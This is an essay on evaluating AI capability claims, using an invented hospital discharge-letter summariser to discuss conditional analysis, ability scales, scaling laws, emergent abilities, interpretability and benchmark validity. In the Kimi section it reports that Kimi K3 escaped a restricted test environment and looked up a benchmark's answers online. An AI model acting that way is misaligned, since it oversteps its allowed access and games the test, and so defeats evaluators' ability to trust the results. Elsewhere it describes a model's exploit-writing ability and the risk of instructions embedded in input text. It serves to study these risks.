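**Which background conditions count.** For a general claim about the model, any set of conditions can qualify. For a claim about a particular deployment, the evaluator holds fixed whatever the user cannot change, which in a web application is usually everything except the prompt. Suppose a perfect filter blocks every harmful text that a model would otherwise produce. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its general capability but lacks the capability in that deployment. Conversely, if Kevin has memorised a particular set of vases, he cannot detect forgeries in general, but he could do good work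 for an auctioneer who handles only those vases.

Assessment conditions can greatly affect how well a model performs. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, suggests that policymakers may need to specify which tools, such as web search or a calculator, a model has during an assessment.

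If Kevin sorts only Yuan dynasty vases, his results are evidence about how he would sort Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. A developer must likewise decide whether results on letters from a heart clinic are evidence about letters from a maternity ward. Harding and Sharadin refuse to define a capability by a benchmark, partly because most tasks have no benchmark. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

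The analysis sets no figure for how reliably a model must succeed. Harding and Sharadin note that the threshold depends on the capability, since a single success may be cause for concern when the capability is harmful, such as producing hate speech. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a given problem. Success is practically impossible below a tiny value ε and reliable above a chosen value δ. Between the two, a correct answer may be a lucky guess.

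An evaluator also has to decide which letters to average over. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour within "slices", which are groups of similar test items. A model with a 90% success rate could handle nearly all letters with up to five drugs and fail on most letters with fifteen. Patients taking fifteen drugs probably need the summary most, so the developer should report the results for their letters separately.

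### An invented test of the discharge-letter model

The numbers in this example are invented. The developer collects 200 real letters. A summary succeeds if it includes every diagnosis, medication change and appointment, contains no false statement, and meets the chosen reading level. The developer requires the model to succeed in at least 90% of its attempts.

It then tests the same model in two set-ups. In the checklist set-up, the model receives the letter as clean text, with a long prompt that lists what to include and tells it to go through the list before writing. In the chat set-up, a nurse copies the letter from the hospital's records, which scrambles its tables, and types "explain this". Sometimes the model does not attempt the task, and instead refuses to discuss medical records or writes a general leaflet about the disease.

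| Set-up (invented figures) | Letters | Attempts | Successes | Successes per attempt | Successes per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 200 | 190 | 184 | 97% | 92% |
| Chat | 200 | 120 | 84 | 70% | 42% |

The model passes in the checklist set-up and fails in the chat set-up. It has the capability under the conditional analysis, because passing under one suitable set of background conditions is enough. The poor result in the chat set-up is a performance failure, like Kevin's mistakes in a dark room.

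The developer may therefore say that, with the checklist prompt and clean text, its model produced an acceptable summary for 92% of 200 letters of a stated kind. It should not quote the 97% alone, because a patient whose letter the model refused has no summary. The unqualified claim that the model "can summarise discharge letters" is true on the conditional analysis, but it will mislead a hospital that has only the chat window. To make the claim about its product, the developer could build in the checklist prompt and ensure that letters arrive as clean text. If the developer chose that prompt from forty candidates because it scored best on these letters, it should test the prompt again on new ones, because the prompt's lead may be partly due to luck.

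A claim about what users can do with a model needs further evidence. Harding and Sharadin distinguish "*M* is able to φ" from "*U* is able to φ using *M*", where *U* is a user, and leave the second for other work. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with a model that could not create it alone. In the discharge-letter example, nurses might do better than 42% once they learn to ask more precisely, or might fail to notice the bad summaries.

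Separating attempts from successes also helps the developer decide what to fix. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples in the prompt mainly get a model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed. The chat set-up needs both the examples and the step-by-step instruction.

### Are capabilities too easy to have?

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses the conditional analysis to explain what a capability is, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) draws on its warning against equating performance with competence. But a definition may overstate what models can do if it requires only one favourable set of conditions out of a practically unlimited number.

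The obvious way to exploit it is to paste a finished summary into the prompt and ask the model to repeat that summary. Harding and Sharadin can exclude this case because the output would not change if the evaluator changed a dose in the letter, so the model would not count as trying to summarise the letter.

Their reply works less well when the prompt supplies only part of the answer. Suppose that, for every letter, a pharmacist lists the changed drugs and explains each one in plain language, and the model turns the list into paragraphs. If a dose in the letter changes, the pharmacist's list changes and so does the output. The combination passes the behavioural test, but the pharmacist has done most of the work. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a prompting strategy permits this because it allows any procedure that turns a query into an input. An evaluator has to limit how much help the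 conditions may give, or ascribe the capability to the model and the pharmacist together.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) provides a way to measure how much the help contributes. It defines a model's capability at a task *X* as a probability of success that depends on *a*, the state of the steps that come before *X*:

Cap(*X*; *a*) = P(*X* = 1 | do(*A* = *a*))

Here *X* = 1 means success, and "do" means that the evaluator sets the state deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur. The success rate is called natural capability when the evaluator leaves the earlier steps to the model, intrinsic capability when the evaluator supplies correct results for those steps, and resilience capability when the evaluator supplies wrong ones. For the discharge letters, the developer could run the test without the pharmacist's list, with a correct list, and with a list that contains errors. The result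 without the list is the relevant one for a hospital that has no pharmacist to spare.

The "if" clause creates another difficulty. Read as a plain if-then statement, the condition is true of a model that never tries, just as "every patient in this ward is healthy" is true of an empty ward. Even UNIFORM would then have every capability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, and an evaluator can follow this advice by setting a minimum number of attempts. Otherwise, a model that attempted only the ten shortest letters and got them right would have a perfect record.

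Harding and Sharadin themselves discuss a related counterexample, in which a developer tunes a model so well that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. The model seems to have lost the capability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest adding a condition from the literature on human ability, that some action practically available to the model would typically lead to success. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as that action. Today's tuning is less thorough than in this example. They argue that it mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, and that this is why the right prompt can bring the behaviour back.

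*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has a capability only if its average performance over many queries and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and withstands small changes of wording. If the two set-ups in the invented test count equally, the model succeeds on 67% of letters on average, which would fail a 90% standard. The model could still have what the paper calls a "latent" capability, which prompting can bring out, whereas an absent capability requires further training.

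The conditional analysis makes capabilities easy to have, which is an advantage for some purposes. Someone worried that a model could help with a dangerous task wants to know whether any prompt would work, because a determined user may find it. A hospital wants to know how the model will perform on the prompts its staff will use. A developer can use the conditional analysis in both cases if it states the conditions every time.

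The same feature makes it harder to show that a model lacks a capability. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, a model is unable to do a task only if it would not succeed reliably under any set of conditions, and no evaluator can test every set.

### Capability as a position on a scale

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues instead treat a capability as a quantity, measured by how difficult a task can become before the system fails. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), they describe generality as comprehensive performance up to a certain level of difficulty.

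In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a working method. They wrote rubrics for rating a task from 0 to "5 and above" on each of 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of applied science, and used GPT-4o to apply them to 16,108 test items. A model's ability on one scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success on items whose other demands are no higher. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

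This definition separates a model's ability from the difficulty of the test. Llama answered 62% of the relevant science items correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding many more copies of the hardest items would lower its average to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The method can also explain a failure. A model with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a task that demands level 4 on that scale, however strong it is on the others.

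A developer should not mistake the ability score for a level at which the model is dependable. Zhou and colleagues fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*d* − *a*)))

where *d* is the demand of the task, *a* is the model's ability and *s* is the steepness of the curve. When *d* equals *a*, the model succeeds half the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it needs tasks whose demand is lower than *a* by about 2.2/*s*. With an invented ability of 4 and a steepness of 1.5, that means tasks up to about level 2.5. If the developer claimed that this model "can handle level 4 letters", half of the summaries at that level would fail.

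The scale has the advantage of turning a yes-or-no question into one of degree. The study, since published in *Nature*, bears on the dispute over whether AI can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), both sides were partly right, because their tests demanded very different levels of reasoning. Two hospitals could disagree in a similar way if one tried the product on simple letters and the other on complicated ones.

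The approach depends on good scales, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the levels have no ground truth. They also measure the volume of work separately, because small risks of error add up over a long task. A failure on a long letter with many simple items therefore need not lower the model's score for medical knowledge.

The scale and the conditional analysis are compatible. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) favours measuring capabilities over reporting scores and says that this view of capability broadly corresponds to Harding and Sharadin's. Burden also warns against treating an abstract quantity such as "maze-solving ability" as a concrete thing inside the system. Researchers have to show that the quantity is useful, above all by using it to predict how the system will do on new tasks.

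### Models as approximators of functions

In Schlangen's account, the evaluator only has to compare the mapping that a prompt induces, written f̂, with the intended one, f\*, and so doesn't need to ask what the model is trying to do. The checklist prompt and the words "explain this" may induce different mappings, one close to f\* and one far from it. The evaluator can measure both distances without deciding whether a single capability produces both mappings.

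Schlangen also describes an ideal system, which does not yet exist, as a standard for real ones. An informed layperson could get it to perform any desirable task by describing the task naturally, without learning the model's quirks. Small changes in the description would make no difference. The system would cope with extreme inputs, and no text in the input could divert it from its task. The last requirement matters for discharge letters because a doctor may well write "ignore the previous medication list", which the model should treat as information about the patient's drugs, not as an instruction.

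These requirements usefully add to the conditional analysis, which counts a capability even if only a specialist could find the prompt that brings it out. A developer who says that anyone can use its product for discharge letters needs evidence that ordinary descriptions of the task work too. But in the comparison with f\*, a model could match f\* on every test letter from memory if the letters were in its training data, a weakness that the "if" clause was meant to repair. Schlangen recognises this, and his questions for evaluators include whether a mapping reflects memorisation or real generalisation.

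### Capability without a use plan

None of these definitions mentions a use plan. On the conditional analysis, a model has a capability if suitable background conditions exist, even if nobody has ever set them up. It could be able to summarise discharge letters before anyone thought of giving it one. It can also have capabilities that nobody wants it to use, such as writing convincing fraudulent emails, and having them does not make them its function.

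To ascribe a function to a product, a developer needs to give people a plan for using it, and that plan largely determines the background conditions. If the plan is for nurses to paste letters into a chat window and ask for an explanation, the developer has to show that the product works under those conditions. In the invented test, the model's 92% success rate with the checklist prompt would establish that it has the capability, but would not justify recommending the chat window, where the model failed with 116 of the 200 letters.

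## Why makers do not know everything their models can do

Makers of most products, such as hair dryers, know from the design what the product can do. Developers of language models choose the architecture, the training text and the training procedure. But the procedure sets the billions of internal numbers that determine how the model handles a discharge letter, and no engineer picks any of those numbers for a purpose. *AI governance challenges part 1*, a policy paper from the European think tank CFG, describes current models as "grown, not built" and concludes that, for now, researchers can find out what a model can do only by watching it in use or testing it.

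### Predicting the next token

Pre-training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. Researchers measure the model's error by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token, averaged over a large body of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

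Many skills help with predicting text. Someone predicting the next line of a worked sum does better if they can add, and someone predicting the end of a discharge letter does better if they know which drugs doctors prescribe after a heart attack. But the training objective does not require any particular skill, and the algorithm keeps any adjustment that lowers the average error. So even a developer who fully understands the objective cannot tell from it whether the model has learned to add, memorised common sums or picked up a shortcut.

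### What scaling laws forecast

Developers can forecast the loss itself fairly well. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller training runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022. In the usual symbols it is:

L(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- **L** is the loss.
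- ***N*** is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- ***D*** is the number of tokens in the training text.
- ***E*** is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- ***A*, *B*, α and β** are positive constants that researchers estimate from the smaller runs.

With values close to those Hoffmann and colleagues published, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a loss of about 1.70 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94. Doubling the parameters shrinks the middle term by about 0.02, which lowers the loss to about 1.92. Nobody can tell from that change whether the larger model will explain diabetic kidney disease correctly.

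Makers can miss a new ability partly because the loss is an average over tokens. Suppose that one token in 10,000 states the dose of a drug, and that the probability the model gives the right dose rises from below 1% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls from about 5 to about 0.1, a huge improvement for a patient, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005.

The formula also counts training tokens the same way whatever their subject, so a trillion tokens of medical text and a trillion tokens of computer code have the same *D*. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained with the same amount of computing can perform differently on tasks because their training data differed. The formula covers only pre-training, with no term for the later training, the prompt or the tools, all of which affect whether a hospital gets a usable summary.

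Even forecasting the loss takes work. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the size of each adjustment. They could not estimate a reliable law from only 4 or 16 combinations at each model size, but they got an accurate one from 256. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to larger models.

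The same paper describes a regularity that is more useful for capability claims. Models pre-trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. A developer who has tested one such model thoroughly therefore has some reason to expect similar results from another. But somebody has to test the first model, and different later training could give the two models different capabilities.

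### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. On some tasks, including certain kinds of arithmetic, models below a certain size scored at or near chance, and larger ones scored much better. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would not have known to expect this improvement.

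Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its score is *p*^10. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A measure that gave credit for each correct token would have shown the improvement earlier.

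This is a good explanation of many sudden jumps, but the jumps still matter to users. A patient needs a summary that includes every change of medication, so a hospital has good reason to use the all-or-nothing score. A developer can learn from Schaeffer and colleagues to track partial success in its earlier models too, because a model that fails completely on the strict score may be close to succeeding.

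Later work found that changing how a task is scored does not remove every jump in performance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite research in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". They also checked how performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as pre-training loss fell. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to fit a curve or showed no trend.

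The trend for a single task could also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one group's models but improved steadily in another's. The two groups had set up the test differently, for example in the number of answer choices, so some of the irregularity may reflect poor measurement. On a reading test, one group's results appeared to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The other group's models covered a wider range and showed a clearer trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better techniques may make such forecasts more dependable.

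Other researchers are more optimistic about broad benchmarks. *Capability Salience Vector* cites a 2024 study by Owen, which found that performance on two large collections of tasks followed a predictable S-shaped curve. The two results are compatible because irregularities in individual tasks can cancel out when averaged. A developer might therefore forecast its next model's overall score quite well and still be wrong about the model's performance on discharge letters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes replacing fixed formulas with a neural network that learns to predict task performance, and says that reliable prediction "remains a challenge".

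### Capabilities found after training or release

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model, to replace older ones. Users soon discovered that it played chess well when given a game record in standard notation to continue. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested it against chess engines and estimated its rating at about 1750 Elo, roughly the level of a good club player, although it made illegal moves in 16% of the games. OpenAI's chat models, including the more advanced GPT-4, played less dependably.

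That December, OpenAI researchers disclosed that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games, filtered to those between players rated 1800 or higher. The completion model may have learned from similar games, in which case someone at OpenAI had reason to expect it to play some chess. But they could not have worked out from the data how well it would play, or that users would get better chess from it than from a more advanced chat model.

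The CFG paper quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. A million users try far more prompts than any test team. They are less helpful for measuring how often something works, since people tend to share successes.

Developers also find capabilities between training and release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at attacking software. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in internal testing, Anthropic's staff were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws in a program into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete attack. This ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for giving the model to a limited group of organisations instead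 of releasing it generally.

Outside testers also found a large advance. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access, whereas the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level security tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI gathered about fifteen security benchmarks and called the model a major advance in developing exploits, which are working methods of taking advantage of a flaw.

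Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for these skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic "didn't train" the model on security-related tasks. A developer that does not train a model to write exploits can still include security advisories, bug fixes and secure programming exercises in its coding material. Anthropic's statement is therefore good evidence that it did not aim for this level of skill, but weaker evidence that the skill arose without relevant training material.

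Mythos Preview also differs from the chess case in that Anthropic was already testing its models for hacking ability, so it could find the advance and decide what to do about it before release. Developers are less likely to catch a capability they have no particular reason to test for.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If training data produces capabilities, a developer might try to control them by choosing the data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company did not want an open model to extend the frontier of hacking capability. Its previous model, Kimi K3, had attracted attention in August. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking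 skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had escaped from a restricted test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

Moonshot noticed that the new model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as the company increased its later training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced this to two sources. One was security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and the final tuning. The other was security tasks in the reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Maier comments that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. Moonshot may not have intended to teach the skill, but the model did practise on security tasks, so the skill was not entirely accidental.

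The company removed the security material at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It compared the resulting model with a version trained with that material included. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice.

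| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material left in | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, but it also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The test may understate the effect, because allowing three attempts at each task pushes both scores towards the top. If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, the model would succeed on about 54% of single attempts without the removal and 43% with it.

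At least two things could explain why so much of the skill survived. First, to write an exploit, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unexpected input, run experiments and correct mistakes. Moonshot kept ordinary programming tasks, which provide practice in all of this. Second, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, so the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pre-training. The comparison therefore measures the effect of removing material late. A developer who excluded it from the beginning might see a larger drop.

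An independent test in December also found considerable skill in the released model. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reports that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three simulated networks built for practising attacks. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Developers can evidently influence a capability through the training data, but Moonshot had to test both versions of the model to find out by how much. Adding or removing material on a subject is not enough to justify a claim that the model can or cannot do the corresponding task. Training the discharge-letter model on 10,000 such letters would give its developer reason to expect better summaries, but the developer would still have to check them.

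### What interpretability can supply

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to try to learn how it produces its outputs. If they fully succeeded, developers would have something like the hair-dryer engineer's knowledge, but they would get it after building the product instead of before.

Examining a model can expose faults that its test score doesn't show. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan discuss an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Researchers found that it relied on snow in the background, which was common in the pictures of wolves. Someone who knew this could predict that the classifier would fail on a husky in the snow, even if it had classified every test picture correctly.

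Researchers can now trace some of how a language model produces an answer. In March 2025 an Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When the team asked the model how it had got the answer, the reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A developer who relied on that description would have been wrong about the mechanism. But the team reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and working out what the model did on even a short prompt took hours.

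For the discharge letters, such tracing might reveal that the model finds a drug's dose by its position in a table. The developer could then predict trouble with letters whose tables lose their layout when copied, and test those first. This would be valuable design knowledge, but about only one part of the task. A trace shows how the model handled one prompt, whereas an engineer's knowledge of a hair dryer covers the whole device in normal use. To support a general claim, researchers would have to show that the model uses the same mechanism across the range of letters and that nothing else in the model overrides it.

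Grote and colleagues note that leading techniques for explaining a model's decisions can be wrong, disagree with one another and be deliberately manipulated. A developer who cites an explanation as evidence therefore needs reason to trust the method that produced it. The best check is to test whether the explanation correctly predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs.

### Relying on an opaque model

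Philosophers disagree about whether a good test record can justify relying on a model whose workings nobody understands. Grote and colleagues describe a sceptical argument by Duede, who thinks that people rely on a scientific instrument because they can assess the theory behind its procedure, and that they need similar insight to rely on an expert. An opaque model offers no such insight, so people can rely on it only by brute induction, inferring that it will keep working because it has worked so far. Duede concludes that philosophers need a new concept of reliability, but leaves open what it would be.

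Supporters of computational reliabilism, the view that Durán defends, look for four safeguards instead: formal checks and benchmark results, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and the judgement of relevant experts. Grote and colleagues object that the last two assume that the field has settled standards, which new AI systems may disrupt. For example, medical bodies don't even agree on what reading level discharge summaries should have, so experts could approve the same summaries for different reasons.

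Brute induction is stronger than its name suggests when a tester draws the cases at random. Suppose a developer tests a finished product on *n* letters, drawn independently from those that a hospital will go on producing. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed success rate differs from the true one by δ or more:

P(difference ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*δ²)

For 200 letters and a difference of ten percentage points, the limit is 2e^(−4), or just under 4%. The calculation does not depend on how the product works, so the limit is the same for a checklist program and an opaque neural network.

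This kind of testing assumes that the test letters and the future letters come from the same source. Grote and colleagues describe several ways this can fail. Conditions may change, as when the COVID-19 virus mutated and early symptoms lost their predictive value. The system itself may also change the conditions. For example, doctors who know that a product will rewrite their letters for patients may start to abbreviate more. The test letters must also not have been used to choose the model or the prompt.

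A developer without design knowledge has to retest whenever a change in the letters, the users or the model might matter, and often cannot tell in advance which changes those are.

A good test record can therefore justify a claim about one hospital's letters, as long as the plan of use stays fixed and conditions stay much the same. It gives far less support to a claim that a product "can summarise any document". Grote and colleagues ask how anyone could precisely estimate the performance of a model whose scope of application has no clear bounds. To draw a random sample of 200 from "any document", a developer would first have to decide which documents to include.

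## What test scores show about a task

Developers often support a capability claim with a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The score measures how well one system answered those items. The claim usually covers other items, other users or a broader ability, so the developer has to infer it from the score.

### From a score to a claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a measurement, such as 15 correct answers to 20 problems, from the claim that somebody bases on it. It also distinguishes claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. A construct is something abstract, such as mathematical reasoning, which an evaluator can measure only through signs of it.

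Salaudeen and colleagues regard solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad as reasonable evidence that a system can also solve textbook problems in linear algebra. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, because expert reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability. The same score can support one claim and not another, so they assess claims instead of declaring whole tests valid or invalid.

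How much evidence a developer needs depends on the distance between what it measured and what it claims:

- If the developer measured the very thing it claims, it has to show that the test items cover the relevant cases and that the result holds in the setting the claim is about.
- If it measured one criterion and claims another, it also has to show that the first predicts the second.
- If it claims a construct, it has to show that the test measures that construct and not something else.

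### Three kinds of validity

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers the relevant cases. If a developer claims that an AI can summarize hospital discharge letters in general, a test on 200 letters from a heart clinic has poor content validity, however carefully the developer scores the summaries. A test also has poor content validity if its scoring sheet checks the drugs but ignores the appointments.

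Criterion validity is the degree to which a test agrees with an accepted standard or predicts a later outcome. Suppose the developer scores each summary automatically by counting the words it shares with a doctor's version. A summary that says "keep taking warfarin" where the doctor wrote "stop taking warfarin" would get nearly full marks. The developer could discover this flaw by asking pharmacists to score the same summaries and comparing the two sets of scores. It could also check whether high-scoring summaries lead more patients to take the right drugs a week later.

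Construct validity, or whether a test measures the intended ability, matters most for claims about constructs. A developer claiming that its product "explains medicine clearly" might cite a readability formula that rewards short words and sentences. Scores on a valid test should rise and fall with other measures of clear explanation, such as how well patients can restate the information in their own words, and should not depend mainly on something unrelated. A readability score may fail the second requirement because a summary can score better by leaving out the difficult parts.

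Salaudeen and colleagues add external validity, or whether results carry over to other settings, and consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the test. For example, if developers competed on readability scores, they might train their models to leave out information that patients need.

Claims about constructs, such as reasoning ability, are especially hard to support because researchers have not agreed on how these abilities relate to one another in AI systems, or to the tests meant to measure them. The developer of the discharge-letter product can avoid much of this difficulty by making a claim about a criterion instead. For example, rather than claiming that the product "understands medicine", the developer can report that "in 92% of 200 letters, the summary met our published standard", which pharmacists can check.

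### What a science test supports

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), applies the framework to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% correctly. Some developers have presented high scores on GPQA as evidence of graduate-level reasoning.

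The brief concludes that a high score on GPQA mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences, a developer would need tests in other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and questions without answer options. A high score gives little support to the claim that the model can reason generally, because GPQA leaves out, for example, logical puzzles and philosophical problems.

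Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are subjective. Their brief says GPQA shows that its results carry over to other graduate-level assessments, but their *Measurement to Meaning* says nobody can verify this without comparing GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. The more cautious reading is safer, so even the narrow claim needs some checking.

A developer selling a tool that writes discharge summaries needs more evidence than a medical exam score. The exam tests whether the model can choose the right answer to a short question, but not whether it can find three medication changes in a four-page letter and explain them to a worried patient.

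### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well researchers justify the benchmarks they publish. The review started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, which a keyword search reduced to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a language model, screened out unsuitable articles, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

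Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. People understand "harmlessness", for example, in different ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 39% took at least some of their items from readily available data, a practice known as convenience sampling.

Convenience sampling can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam whose questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple because students sit it without calculators. A model's score therefore doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers. Discharge letters from a teaching file could mislead a developer in the same way, since lecturers probably choose clear ones.

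Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a third compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 articles for the review, and their agreement was only moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and benchmarks published in specialist journals, so its percentages may not hold for a developer's in-house tests or for medical ones. Still, a developer cannot assume that a benchmark has been validated just because it appeared at a good conference.

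Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The table pairs each with a way to follow it for the discharge letters.

| Recommendation | For the discharge letters |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | State what a successful summary contains and which patients it is for |
| Measure only that | Check that the model is not losing marks over the file format of its answer |
| Use representative items | Draw letters at random from every ward that the claim covers |
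| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | If the letters come from an older benchmark, report what it left out |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some letters unpublished, and check whether the model has seen the others |
| Use statistics to compare models | Report the number of letters and the margin of error |
| Analyse the errors | Find out whether summaries fail because of wrong facts or for an unrelated reason, such as a cut-off text |
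| Justify the test's validity | Explain why a good score should mean that patients get the right information |

### How the evaluator's assumptions affect the result

Even with well-chosen items, an evaluator has to decide how to turn the answers into a statement about ability. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators always rely on a theory of capability to do this but rarely state it.

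Most simply report the average. This follows classical test theory, which in its basic form is:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score, and ε is a random error that averages to zero. The theory treats every item as equally informative. Item response theory, which many standardised exams for people rely on, accounts for differences in how difficult items are and how strongly success on them depends on ability. It relates ability to the chance of success with an S-shaped curve like the one Zhou and colleagues use.

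Psychologists developed both theories for people, whose slips they could treat as random. Jo and Wilson point out that a language model may consistently do better or worse when somebody rewords a question, and a benchmark usually includes only one wording of each question. The average score then partly reflects how the questions were worded.

To measure this effect, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as choosing which of two words comes first in the alphabet. They gave each model every question in its original wording and in 20 rewordings. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and whether it was higher or lower depended on the model and the task. On a task about judging causes, two small models beat larger ones from the same family on the original wording, but the larger models did better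 over the rewordings.

The seven models had one to seven billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size in the best current systems. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were roughly 0 to 8 points on a film-recommendation task and somewhat larger on GPQA.

Jo and Wilson also interpreted the results under different theories. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but item response theory estimated its ability as lower on the task with the easier questions. They then used two methods that estimate separate skills. With the first, they attributed poor film recommendations to weak social reasoning. With the second, they also allowed for a lack of general knowledge, and the models' social reasoning scores were markedly higher.

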